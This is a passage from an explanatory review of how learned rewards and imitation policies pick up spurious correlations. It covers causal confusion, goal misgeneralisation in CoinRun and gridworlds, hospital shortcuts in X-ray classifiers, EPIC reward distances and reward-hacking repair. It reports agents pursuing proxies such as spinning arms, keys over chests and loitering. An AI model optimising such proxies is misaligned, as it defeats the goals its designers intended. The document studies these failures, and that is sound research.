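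In these cases the demonstrator acted on information that the learner didn't have. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes such information from disturbances that are hidden from the demonstrator too, such as a gust of wind that moves the car and jerks the steering wheel at the same time. These disturbances are noise that can look like a reason for the action. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) lists learning rewards with unobservable causes as an open challenge.

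### Uneven attention

*How much the person cares → how consistently they act ← how closely they attend*

A person may also see a feature and fail to act on it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance to the laptop doesn't matter or the person was busy with other things.

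Their model replaces the single reliability number β with one for each feature:

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + βₖwₖΦₖ(ξ)).

If βᵢ is 0, feature i drops out of the sum whatever its weight wᵢ. A person who cares a lot about the laptop but never thinks of it produces the same distribution of journeys as a person who doesn't care. Partial attention causes a milder problem, because only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the journeys. A weight of 4 with half the attention has the same effect as a weight of 2 with full attention. Merker and colleagues note that existing methods treat inconsistent handling of a feature as evidence of a low weight, whereas they ask the person about it.

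Inattention can also make a learner reward something harmful if the person demonstrating a task plans with an incomplete picture of it. Cognitive scientists call such a picture a construal. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) defines it as the subset of a task's cause-and-effect relations that a person includes in a plan. For example, someone crossing a living room might consider what happens if they pull on the coffee table but not what happens if they bump into the couch.

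Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model attention as a trade-off between how well the resulting plan works and how many objects the person has to keep in mind. A driver who is overtaking can safely ignore a car parked at the roadside. Habits also influence attention, so a driver from southern California may ignore ice. An observer who assumes the driver noticed the ice might infer that the driver likes it. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tends to ignore ice and fitted an inverse reinforcement learning model that could add a bonus for driving on it. The fitted model drove more erratically than the simulated driver and sometimes missed the goal. It also largely avoided one of two ice patches that the simulated driver had crossed about equally often.

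Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe a woman who prefers a bakery in a courtyard but doesn't know she can reach it through an unlocked building. She buys coffee at a fast-food restaurant instead, and an observer who assumes she knows the way to the bakery infers that she prefers the restaurant. In simulated mazes with this structure, a model that inferred only the reward confidently identified the wrong goal as the preferred one. A model that also inferred which routes the person knew about identified the right goal, even though the person reached it in only one maze out of three.

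### Would more recordings of the same kind help?

More recordings help most when the sample has missed rare exceptions, such as lone dogs. But the exceptions must occur where the recordings are made, and Mahmud and colleagues warn that more journeys from the same source may add nothing new. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar distinguish strong correlations, which enough data can overcome, from combinations that never occur. In one of their experiments, the labeller's aim (helpfulness or harmlessness) completely determined the type of prompt in the training data. All three of their reward models scored just below 55% on the missing combinations of aim and prompt type, where guessing would give 50%.

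More drives by drivers A and B would leave Church Street's share at 83% and only make the learner more certain of it. Adding sources can do harm if each brings its own correlation. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but tied each to its own task, one model's success on new combinations fell to zero. In a separate test with a real robot, they added recordings of a third object, and success on new combinations rose from 20% to 75%. The recordings helped because they showed the same task from both viewpoints.

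More data does not stop a learner from confusing means with ends either, since the second theorem of Marklund and colleagues already assumes unlimited comparisons. The learner needs a better model of how people choose. Another million patient records will not reveal the role of blood pressure if they also leave it out. When people attend to features unevenly, more demonstrations determine the product βᵢwᵢ but not the weight wᵢ, so a person who never thinks about the laptop could give any number of demonstrations without showing whether it matters to them.

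## What goes wrong when the system moves to a new site?

*CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that copies people making coffee, in demonstrations where the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and it will continue to grasp the cup if a bowl is beside it.

Features like the cup and the bowl can stop occurring together for two reasons. Someone can move the system to a site where the features occur separately, or the system's own choices can lead it into situations that the demonstrators rarely entered, even at the same site.

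### When the site changes

A new site may have different objects, layout, dynamics or customs. The harm depends on how often features that occurred together in the demonstrations appear separately at the new site. A car with the pedestrians-only reward drives on when it meets a lone dog. With the same penalties as before, 4 for hitting a dog and 1 for stopping, this is 3 worse than stopping each time. Suppose that lone dogs appear in 1 scene in 10,000 at site A, where the drivers recorded their demonstrations, and in 1 scene in 20 at site B.

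| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per scene | 0.0003 | 0.15 |
| Chance that 1,000 test scenes contain no lone dog | 90% | practically zero |
| Scenes needed for a 95% chance of at least one lone dog | about 30,000 | 59 |

The reward is equally wrong at both sites, but the error does 500 times as much harm at site B. An engineer who tests the car on 1,000 scenes from site A will probably see no mistakes. Even if the test includes one lone dog, the car handles the other 999 scenes correctly, and the engineer may attribute the failure to chance.

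The frequencies can also change while the system stays at the same site. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that trains on streets with heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic are correlated because both depend on the daily cycle of sun and human activity. If a special event fills the streets at night, the car encounters an unfamiliar combination of darkness and heavy traffic on roads it already knows.

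### When the system's own choices separate the features

Suppose site A has a short cut past a dog park. The human drivers avoid it because of the dogs, which is one reason lone dogs are so rare in their recordings. If the learner uses only where the drivers stopped, and not which routes they chose, the learned reward won't discourage the car from taking the short cut. If a tenth of the car's scenes are on the short cut, and 1 in 20 of those contains a lone dog, the car meets lone dogs about 50 times as often as the drivers did. Its average loss per scene is then about 0.015 instead of 0.0003, although nothing at the site has changed. More testing on the drivers' recordings won't reveal the problem, because the recordings follow the drivers' routes.

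In this example the learned reward gives no weight to dogs. A reward that gives positive weight to the wrong feature can do more damage, because optimising it pushes the system towards situations with as much of that feature as possible. In the robot experiments of *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, optimisation drove the policies into states unlike those in the reward's training data.

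*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two small game worlds in which an agent's success changes the situations it meets. Both agents had a correct reward, so the fault lay in what their policies had learned, but the correlation between features broke down in the same way.

In Monster Gridworld, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but when a monster runs into a shielded agent, the monster and the shield are both destroyed. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always around and shields are worth having. In 200-step episodes, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had also experienced the game with no monsters left, and it behaved almost exactly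 like one trained on 200-step episodes.

In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. While the agent is unskilled, getting better at chopping always earns it more reward, so its experience is consistent with both chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. Once it became skilled, it usually cleared the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. In a version where trees could not grow back from zero, it drove them extinct.

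### What happened at real new sites

Most measurements from real new sites are of classifiers, programs that assign a label to an image. Classifiers have no reward function and take no actions, but they can also rely on a feature that is correlated with the right answer only at the training sites.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health, then tested them on images from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured AUC, the probability that a network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

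The network had probably learned, in part, to recognise the hospital. In the data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. A rule that used only the hospital scored 0.861 on the combined test images. Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

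Identifying the hospital can't improve a network's score when all the test patients come from the same one. When tested on each hospital separately, the pneumonia network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana is in line with these figures, so much of the apparent drop came from an inflated score on the test that combined the two hospitals.

Zech and colleagues then varied the correlation directly. They drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and changed only how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital.

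| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the networks scored higher at the hospitals they were trained on and lower in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figures in the last column have wide, overlapping margins of error. But the gap between the two columns is statistically significant for every unbalanced sample.

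A treatment can also reveal the diagnosis. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one. Zech and colleagues warn that such a network might miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a drain.

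*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under realistic changes, includes several moves between sites. Accuracy in detecting tumours fell from 93.2% to 70.3% on tissue images from a new hospital. A score that averages performance over species fell from 47.0 to 31.0 on animal photographs from new camera traps. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) explains that a fixed camera repeatedly photographs the same background, and models learn to exploit it. *WILDS* chose datasets for their large drops and left out some real changes that caused little harm, so these figures don't represent a typical move.

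A lower score may also mean that the new site is harder. *WILDS* controls for this in detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields. On the same test images from new countries, a model scored 49.6% when trained only on other countries and 63.3% when its training data included the new ones. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that a wildlife classifier's accuracy fell from 84.77% on African images to 16.17% on American ones, but this comparison is less controlled because the species differed as well as the backgrounds.

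*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) isolated the correlation by using tissue slides from the same two hospitals throughout. The researchers strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides but kept the two unrelated in the test slides. Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, though two of the six underlying image models lost little accuracy on one breast cancer dataset. A standard statistical correction for differences between hospitals lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 combinations. An earlier study, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), traced errors in classifying cancers to images of other cancer types from the same hospital.

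Driving systems are closer to the car in the example because they choose actions, but the recent cases concern policies rather than learned rewards. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports on a driving model trained only on data from Boston. Its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston and 0.10%, 0.45% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore. The two cities differ in many ways, so these figures don't identify the feature responsible.

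*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a policy trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. In a simulated Boston scene, the policy controlled four cars and still kept to the left. Two of them collided head-on after 3.6 seconds, and none of the four reached its goal.

A correlation in the training data doesn't always mislead. *TerraZero* (2026) trained a driving policy in simulation, without human demonstrations, on maps of American cities, where "keep right" and "follow the lane" always agree. The policy learned to follow the lanes, and in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, it scored 0.747 for realism, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training had included Singapore.

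Waymo's driverless cars keep encountering unexpected situations as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A wrong learned reward is only one of many possible causes of trouble in a new situation.

Learned rewards can fail at a new site for the same reason classifiers do. A reward learner also fits a rule to data, so it can pick up a feature that is useful only at the training sites, and held-out data from those sites won't expose the mistake. But we can't infer the size of the drop in performance from the classifier results, because a classifier's errors don't affect which X-ray comes next, whereas a system that plans with a wrong reward can steer towards situations where the reward is wrong. The error is also harder to measure, since hospitals can compare a classifier's answers with diagnoses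 but nobody has a list of correct reward values for a new site.

### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a car at site B keeps driving towards a lone dog. It may be copying human drivers but relying on the wrong cue. It may have been trained with a correct reward but learned to pursue something else. Or its learned reward may be wrong. The behaviour looks the same in all three cases, but each needs a different fix.

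A policy trained by imitation can depend on a by-product of an action instead of its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a camera view that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes for a pedestrian. A policy can predict braking in the recordings from the light alone. But on the road the light comes on only after the car brakes, so a policy that relies on it never starts braking. A policy trained with the dashboard masked has to rely on the pedestrian instead, and drives well.

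The brake light is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues ran experiments with the same structure. They trained policies for two simulated control tasks and three Atari video games, and gave some of the policies the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. In the three tasks whose results are plotted in the main paper, the policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted held-out demonstrations better than the other policies but scored lower when they played.

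A rule that is useless for driving can still predict the recorded actions very well. If the recordings have ten frames a second and the driver brakes once a minute for two seconds, the rule "repeat the previous action" is wrong only in the frame where braking starts and the frame just after it ends. It predicts 598 of every 600 frames correctly, but a car that starts out not braking and follows this rule will never brake.

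The same problem appeared in a driving test in a realistic video game, which de Haan and colleagues cite. Policies that received the car's recent path predicted held-out data better than policies without it, but covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions on average. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes other variants, such as a policy that has learned that a stopped car stays stopped. It describes the problem as unsolved because no fix for one variant has been shown to work on another. This failure can occur even at the original site, because the by-product stops tracking its cause as soon as the policy takes over from the driver.

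An agent trained with a correct reward can also learn to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, because running right had earned just as much in training as looking for the coin.

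A tester who counted only coins could overestimate how often this agent was looking for them. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game that rewards the agent only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The policy treated a means as an end, as some learned rewards do, even though the reward function used in training was correct.

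Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation to the ambiguity in IRL, since in both cases correlated features fit the training data equally well. Goal misgeneralisation can have worse consequences than a simple breakdown. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and collected more and more negative reward, although it could observe that reward. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, and an agent that does nothing usually scores about zero in this game.

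When the learned reward is wrong, the policy may already be optimal for that reward, so better training or more computing power won't make the car whose reward covers only pedestrians stop for a lone dog.

### How to tell whether the reward is at fault

Engineers can separate these cases by testing the learned reward apart from the policy that behaved badly. The test has two parts:

1. Freeze the learned reward, use it to train a new policy from scratch at the new site or in a simulation of it, and judge the new policy by the intended reward.
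2. Add up the learned reward for the bad policy and for a policy known to be good, and see which total is higher.

In 1,000 scenes at site B, the car meets about 50 lone dogs. The table gives the totals for these encounters under a learned reward that counts dogs correctly and one that ignores them.

| Learned reward | Total for stopping | Total for driving on | New policy trained at site B |
|---|---|---|---|
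| Counts dogs correctly | −50 | −200 | Should learn to stop |
| Ignores dogs | −50 | 0 | Drives on |

If the learned reward ranks stopping above driving on and the new policy stops, the old policy had learned the wrong goal. The reward itself is wrong if it ranks driving on higher. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* uses the ranking in this way to rule out poor policy training as the explanation when a learned reward ranks the bad policy above the good one.

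The CoinRun reward works well for retraining. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin, even though the reward was the same.

Both the ranking and the training of a new policy are necessary. A new policy may do badly only because its training went poorly, and the ranking helps to detect this. But the ranking covers only two policies, so a reward can rank the good policy above the known bad one and still rank another bad policy, which nobody has thought of, above both. Training a new policy may reveal it.

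Good behaviour from the original policy does not show that the learned reward will work for training new ones. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a reward and a policy together for a simulated running robot, then froze the reward and trained new policies on it. When the original policy had more practice between rounds of feedback, it performed better, but the new policies performed worse. They suspect that the feedback then covered mostly good runs, which would have left the reward with little basis for scoring the clumsy behaviour every new policy starts with.

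Inspecting the reward's values can also mislead. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a small grid world where an extra goal block distorted the learned reward, but a policy trained on that reward still did well. Another learned reward would have sent the agent to an object that destroyed the goal, where it would have earned nothing.

How long the new policy trains also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that its repaired rewards generally worked for new policies. But in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, the policy got worse when it trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair. A reward could therefore pass a short test and still fail under longer optimisation.

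A policy that copies demonstrations has no reward to test, so engineers have to change the suspected by-product directly. In a simulator, they could switch on the brake light while the road is clear. A policy that relies on the light would brake, even though a human driver would carry on.

Researchers working in simulation can run the full test easily because they wrote the intended reward and can use it to train a good policy for comparison. A company that moves its cars to site B has neither that reward nor a policy trained on it, so it would need recorded or simulated scenes of lone dogs there, and people to judge what the car should do in them.

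## What have experiments on learned rewards found?

In a simulator, researchers can hide the intended reward from the learner, let the learner learn a substitute, and compare the two. Jeremy Tien and colleagues did this for three robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

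The learner received comparisons between journeys, not demonstrations. To produce the journeys, the researchers trained a good policy on the true reward, then replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 journeys of very mixed quality, which form 52,326 pairs. In each pair, the researchers labelled the journey with the higher true reward as better. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from these comparisons, then trained a new policy on that learned reward.

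Tien and colleagues then measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better journey in 1,770 new pairs, and how often the new policy succeeded at the task. They also added up the learned reward for the new policy and for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, policy from learned reward | Success, policy from true reward | Learned reward earned by each policy |
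|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 against 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 against 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 against 10.3 |

In all three tasks the worse policy earned more of the learned reward, so the reward was at fault. With the largest dataset, the new policy for a simulated running robot also did badly, but it earned a learned reward of only 190, compared with 816 for the good policy. This points to poor policy training rather than a faulty reward. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs.

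More data helped in some tasks. The success rate in Feeding rose from 0.057 with 780 comparisons to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with 52,326. In Itch Scratching, the success rate never exceeded 0.013.

### What the robots had learned to do

In the Feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. In a one-dimensional version of the task, y is the spoon's position in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward penalises distance from the mouth, so it contains the term −|y|. In front of the mouth, −|y| equals y, so a network that rewards y fits almost all the data. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, however, the term is −10 in the true reward and +10 in the learned one. Consistent with this, the robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

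This network had found a measurement that matters and given it the wrong shape. Removing irrelevant inputs therefore did not help in Feeding.

In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun. The training data contained a slight correlation between high reward and fast rotation, and the network gave rotation a small positive weight. Because a spinning arm can reach very high speeds, even a small weight can produce a large reward. The network had correctly learned that a folded arm is worse than one that reaches the target, but the reward for spinning outweighed this once the arm spun much faster than in the training data. When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs, performance improved drastically. Performance was worse the more of these inputs they left in.

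The Itch Scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. In a proper scratch, the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact, and does not press too hard. The network had all the measurements needed to detect one but did not combine them correctly. Adding one yes-or-no input for whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved the policy.

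### Noisy answers and hidden causes

The answers in the main experiment were always correct. In a further test, Tien and colleagues used a noisily rational judge with β = 1, whose answers were wrong less than 3% of the time. Rewards learned from these answers scored at least as well on test pairs as those learned from perfect answers, but produced much worse policies. Across the noise experiments, some rewards with a validation accuracy of 0.995 did worse than others that were trained on less data and had an accuracy of 0.985.

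Hiding a cause did even more damage. In Feeding, the success rate with a learned reward fell from 0.973 with full information to 0.040 when the researchers hid the state of the food from the reward network, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward rather than for doing the task. The 0.973 is also much higher than the 0.603 in the main experiment, so these figures depend heavily on the set-up.

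Rewards inferred from demonstrations should be open to the same kind of error, because demonstrations also constrain a reward only through comparisons between journeys. But the failure rates may differ, because many IRL methods train a policy alongside the reward and lower the reward for whatever the policy does that the demonstrator doesn't. This ought to discourage spinning once the arm starts to spin. Tien and colleagues tried something similar with comparisons, adding the new policy's journeys to the data over 50 rounds, but the policies still performed poorly.

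### How far apart are two rewards?

Testing a policy evaluates its learned reward only indirectly, and only in the test environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A under either ranking, so its behaviour looks right. But if A becomes unreachable, the learned reward leads it to C, the person's last choice.

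They propose to compare the rewards themselves, with a distance called EPIC:

1. Remove any potential shaping from each reward R by computing C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The average E is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A.
2. Choose a collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over it.
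3. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by harmless shaping, shifting or rescaling, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

Tien and colleagues used EPIC to measure how far the rewards learned by a large and a small network were from the true reward. On the states in the training data, the large network's distance was 0.210, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.91, and the small network's was 0.233. On the states that the policies visited while optimising the learned rewards, the large network's distance rose to 0.707, which corresponds to a correlation of zero, and the small network's rose to 0.598.

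The measured distance between two rewards depends on the states used to measure it. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a maze with a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward except that it was higher at a remote spot than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was below 0.0001 when measured on an expert's paths and 0.017 on random wandering. It was 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which reached the remote spot more often. Policies trained on Mirage did very badly.

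Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance bounds the regret, even in an environment with different dynamics. But the bound is proportional to a number K, which must be at least the largest ratio of how often the optimal policies make a transition to how often it occurs in the coverage distribution. If lone dogs make up 1 in 10,000 scenes in the coverage distribution and 1 in 20 at the new site, K is at least 500 and the bound is very loose. If the coverage distribution contains no lone dogs, there is no bound.

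*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's first step evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC and similar distances are not sound, so a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. Two rewards can have a correlation close to 1 because they share a large component that has no effect on which policy is best, even if the parts that do affect behaviour are opposites.

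### Looking inside a learned reward

EPIC also requires the true reward, which is available only in simulators and benchmarks. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell inspected the reward network instead. To make learning as easy as possible, they gave the network the true reward for every step an expert took.

One of their environments was a small grid in which the goal block appears at either the top left or the bottom right, and the agent earns 1 for covering it. The program that computes the true reward finds the goal in the picture before the move, then checks whether the agent covers that square in the picture after the move. The researchers drew saliency maps, which show how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. The learned reward depended almost entirely on the picture after the move, so it could not be following the program's rule.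 They suspected it followed a simpler rule, which outputs 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not. The two rules agree in training because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

The learned reward network was tested on counterfactual inputs, which are images designed by hand that might never occur in the environment. When the image had no goal block, the network's output was close to 1, although the true reward was 0. When there were two goal blocks and the agent had just reached one of them, the output was close to 0, although the true reward was 1. With many goal blocks, the output was strongly negative.

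This rule explains why a policy trained on the learned reward still did well after the researchers added a second goal block to the grid. The learned reward was slightly negative while both blocks were visible and about 0 when the agent covered one, whereas the true values are 0 and 1. Covering a block still raised the reward, so heading for a block remained the best plan. An object that deletes the goal blocks would mislead the agent, because the learned reward is high for any picture without a goal block.

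The researchers also trained rewards for two Atari games. In Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball. Removing the display from Seaquest made the learned reward much noisier. Without the display, policies trained on the learned reward earned 540 points, and policies trained on the true reward earned 934. With the display, they earned 712 and 1,746. Removing the display therefore did not make the learned reward any worse for training relative to the true reward.

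A saliency map can therefore give reason to suspect a reward, but someone still has to work out whether the dependence it shows would change behaviour. For IRL, the grid result suggests that better labels may not be enough. The network learned the wrong rule even though it was trained on the exact reward for each step, which is more precise information than any demonstrator provides. But an IRL learner has no reward values to predict, so it may learn different shortcuts from the same journeys.

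### Correlations planted on purpose

The misleading correlations in Tien and colleagues' data arose by accident, so it is hard to say how strong they were. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, deliberately built a perfect correlation into their training data. A simulated robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes, and in the training comparisons for each task the larger cube always has the same colour. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward preferred the correct trajectory, where guessing would give 0.5.

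| Task | Camera images, training colours | Camera images, swapped colours | Numerical state, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.540 |
| Push | 1.000 | 0.610 | 0.987 |
| Place | 0.980 | 0.460 | 0.830 |
| Pull | 1.000 | 0.053 | 0.867 |

In the Pull task with camera images, the learned reward went from being right on every pair to being wrong on about 19 in 20. The comparisons supported size and colour equally in every version, so the labels cannot explain why the reward did so much better with numerical inputs. Colour is probably easier than size to extract from an image, which could explain the difference.

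Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks to test for this kind of confusion. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Good journeys go straight to the goal and stop there, so still water predicts success. A reward based on still water would also reward the agent for stopping anywhere else. In the other three tasks, the goal's position or colour follows a fixed pattern 90% of the time in training, and the test breaks the pattern. Low-scoring journeys make up at most a tenth of the data, to imitate real projects where failures are expensive to record.

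The standard method sometimes learned the right reward and sometimes the wrong one from the same kind of data. In a task with lava to avoid, its average return over five runs was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues' remedy selects the journeys whose rank would be most informative, has a person place them in an ordered list, and derives further comparisons from that order. Its average return was 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard method needed about ten times as much comparison data to become equally consistent. The remedy had a higher average in all six tasks, but with so few runs the improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one.

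Reward models for chatbots face the same problem, for example if they reward an answer's length instead of its completeness. Two studies found other shortcuts. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a reward model learned to pick the odd one out from lists such as four fruits and one other food. The rule "pick whatever isn't a fruit" always works on those lists but is useless for four vegetables and a dessert. On new categories the model often did no better than guessing, probably because it had learned that rule. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that reward models that judge text and images together had learned shortcuts that used only the text. These shortcuts worked on data like the training set but failed on other data.

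### Tests that start from demonstrations

In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested whether learners still do what a demonstrator intended when conditions change. A simulated robot pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace in eight tasks, such as lining them up or sorting them by shape. The learner gets ten demonstrations per task, all from one starting arrangement, and each test changes one aspect of the scene. The researchers chose arrangements from which a human observer could work out the goal. A robot that does nothing scores 0 and a perfect demonstrator scores 1.

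Behaviour cloning averaged 0.64 in the original arrangement, 0.52 with new shapes, 0.39 with new colours and 0.14 with a new layout. The other main method, GAIL, trains a network to tell the policy's actions from the demonstrator's and rewards the policy for actions the network classifies as the demonstrator's. It scored 0.72, 0.60, 0.27 and 0.22 in the same four conditions. In some tasks the robot made the same movement wherever the blocks were. Toyer and colleagues also tried Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, but could not get it to work well on most of the tasks.

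These scores measure policies, and nobody trained a new policy on GAIL's reward in the changed scenes, so the poor results could come from the policy, the reward or both. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a real-robot experiment with the same limit. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, sideways if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, the sideways pull mostly appeared with a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot succeeded only 44% of the time. It often failed because it pulled sideways and the book on top fell.

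Gleave and colleagues trained new policies on rewards inferred from demonstrations. They used adversarial IRL, which resembles GAIL but is meant to produce a reusable reward. The task was to steer around a wall to reach a goal. A second maze had the wall in a different place. The table gives average returns under the true reward, where higher is better.

| Source of the reward | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
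|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Comparisons | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies trained alongside the IRL rewards did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the same rewards failed even in the original maze, although learning from comparisons produced a good reward there. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the IRL rewards were reasonable for the transitions the original policies made but not for those a new policy makes while it is learning. This is direct evidence that a policy can behave well during IRL even when the learned reward is bad. It is weaker evidence about correlated features, because the researchers did not deliberately introduce any, and adversarial IRL was also slower and less stable to train than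 the methods that worked.

A learned reward can also be useful when the policy trained alongside it fails. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) applied several IRL methods to ship routes in the Arctic. For one method, the policy trained alongside the reward reached its goal only 4.2% of the time, but the reward could still train a useful new policy. With another recovered reward, the new policy's success rate peaked at 38.5% and then fell to 17.5% as it learned to loiter in high-reward areas instead of finishing the voyage. The most transferable reward led to a success rate of about 81%.

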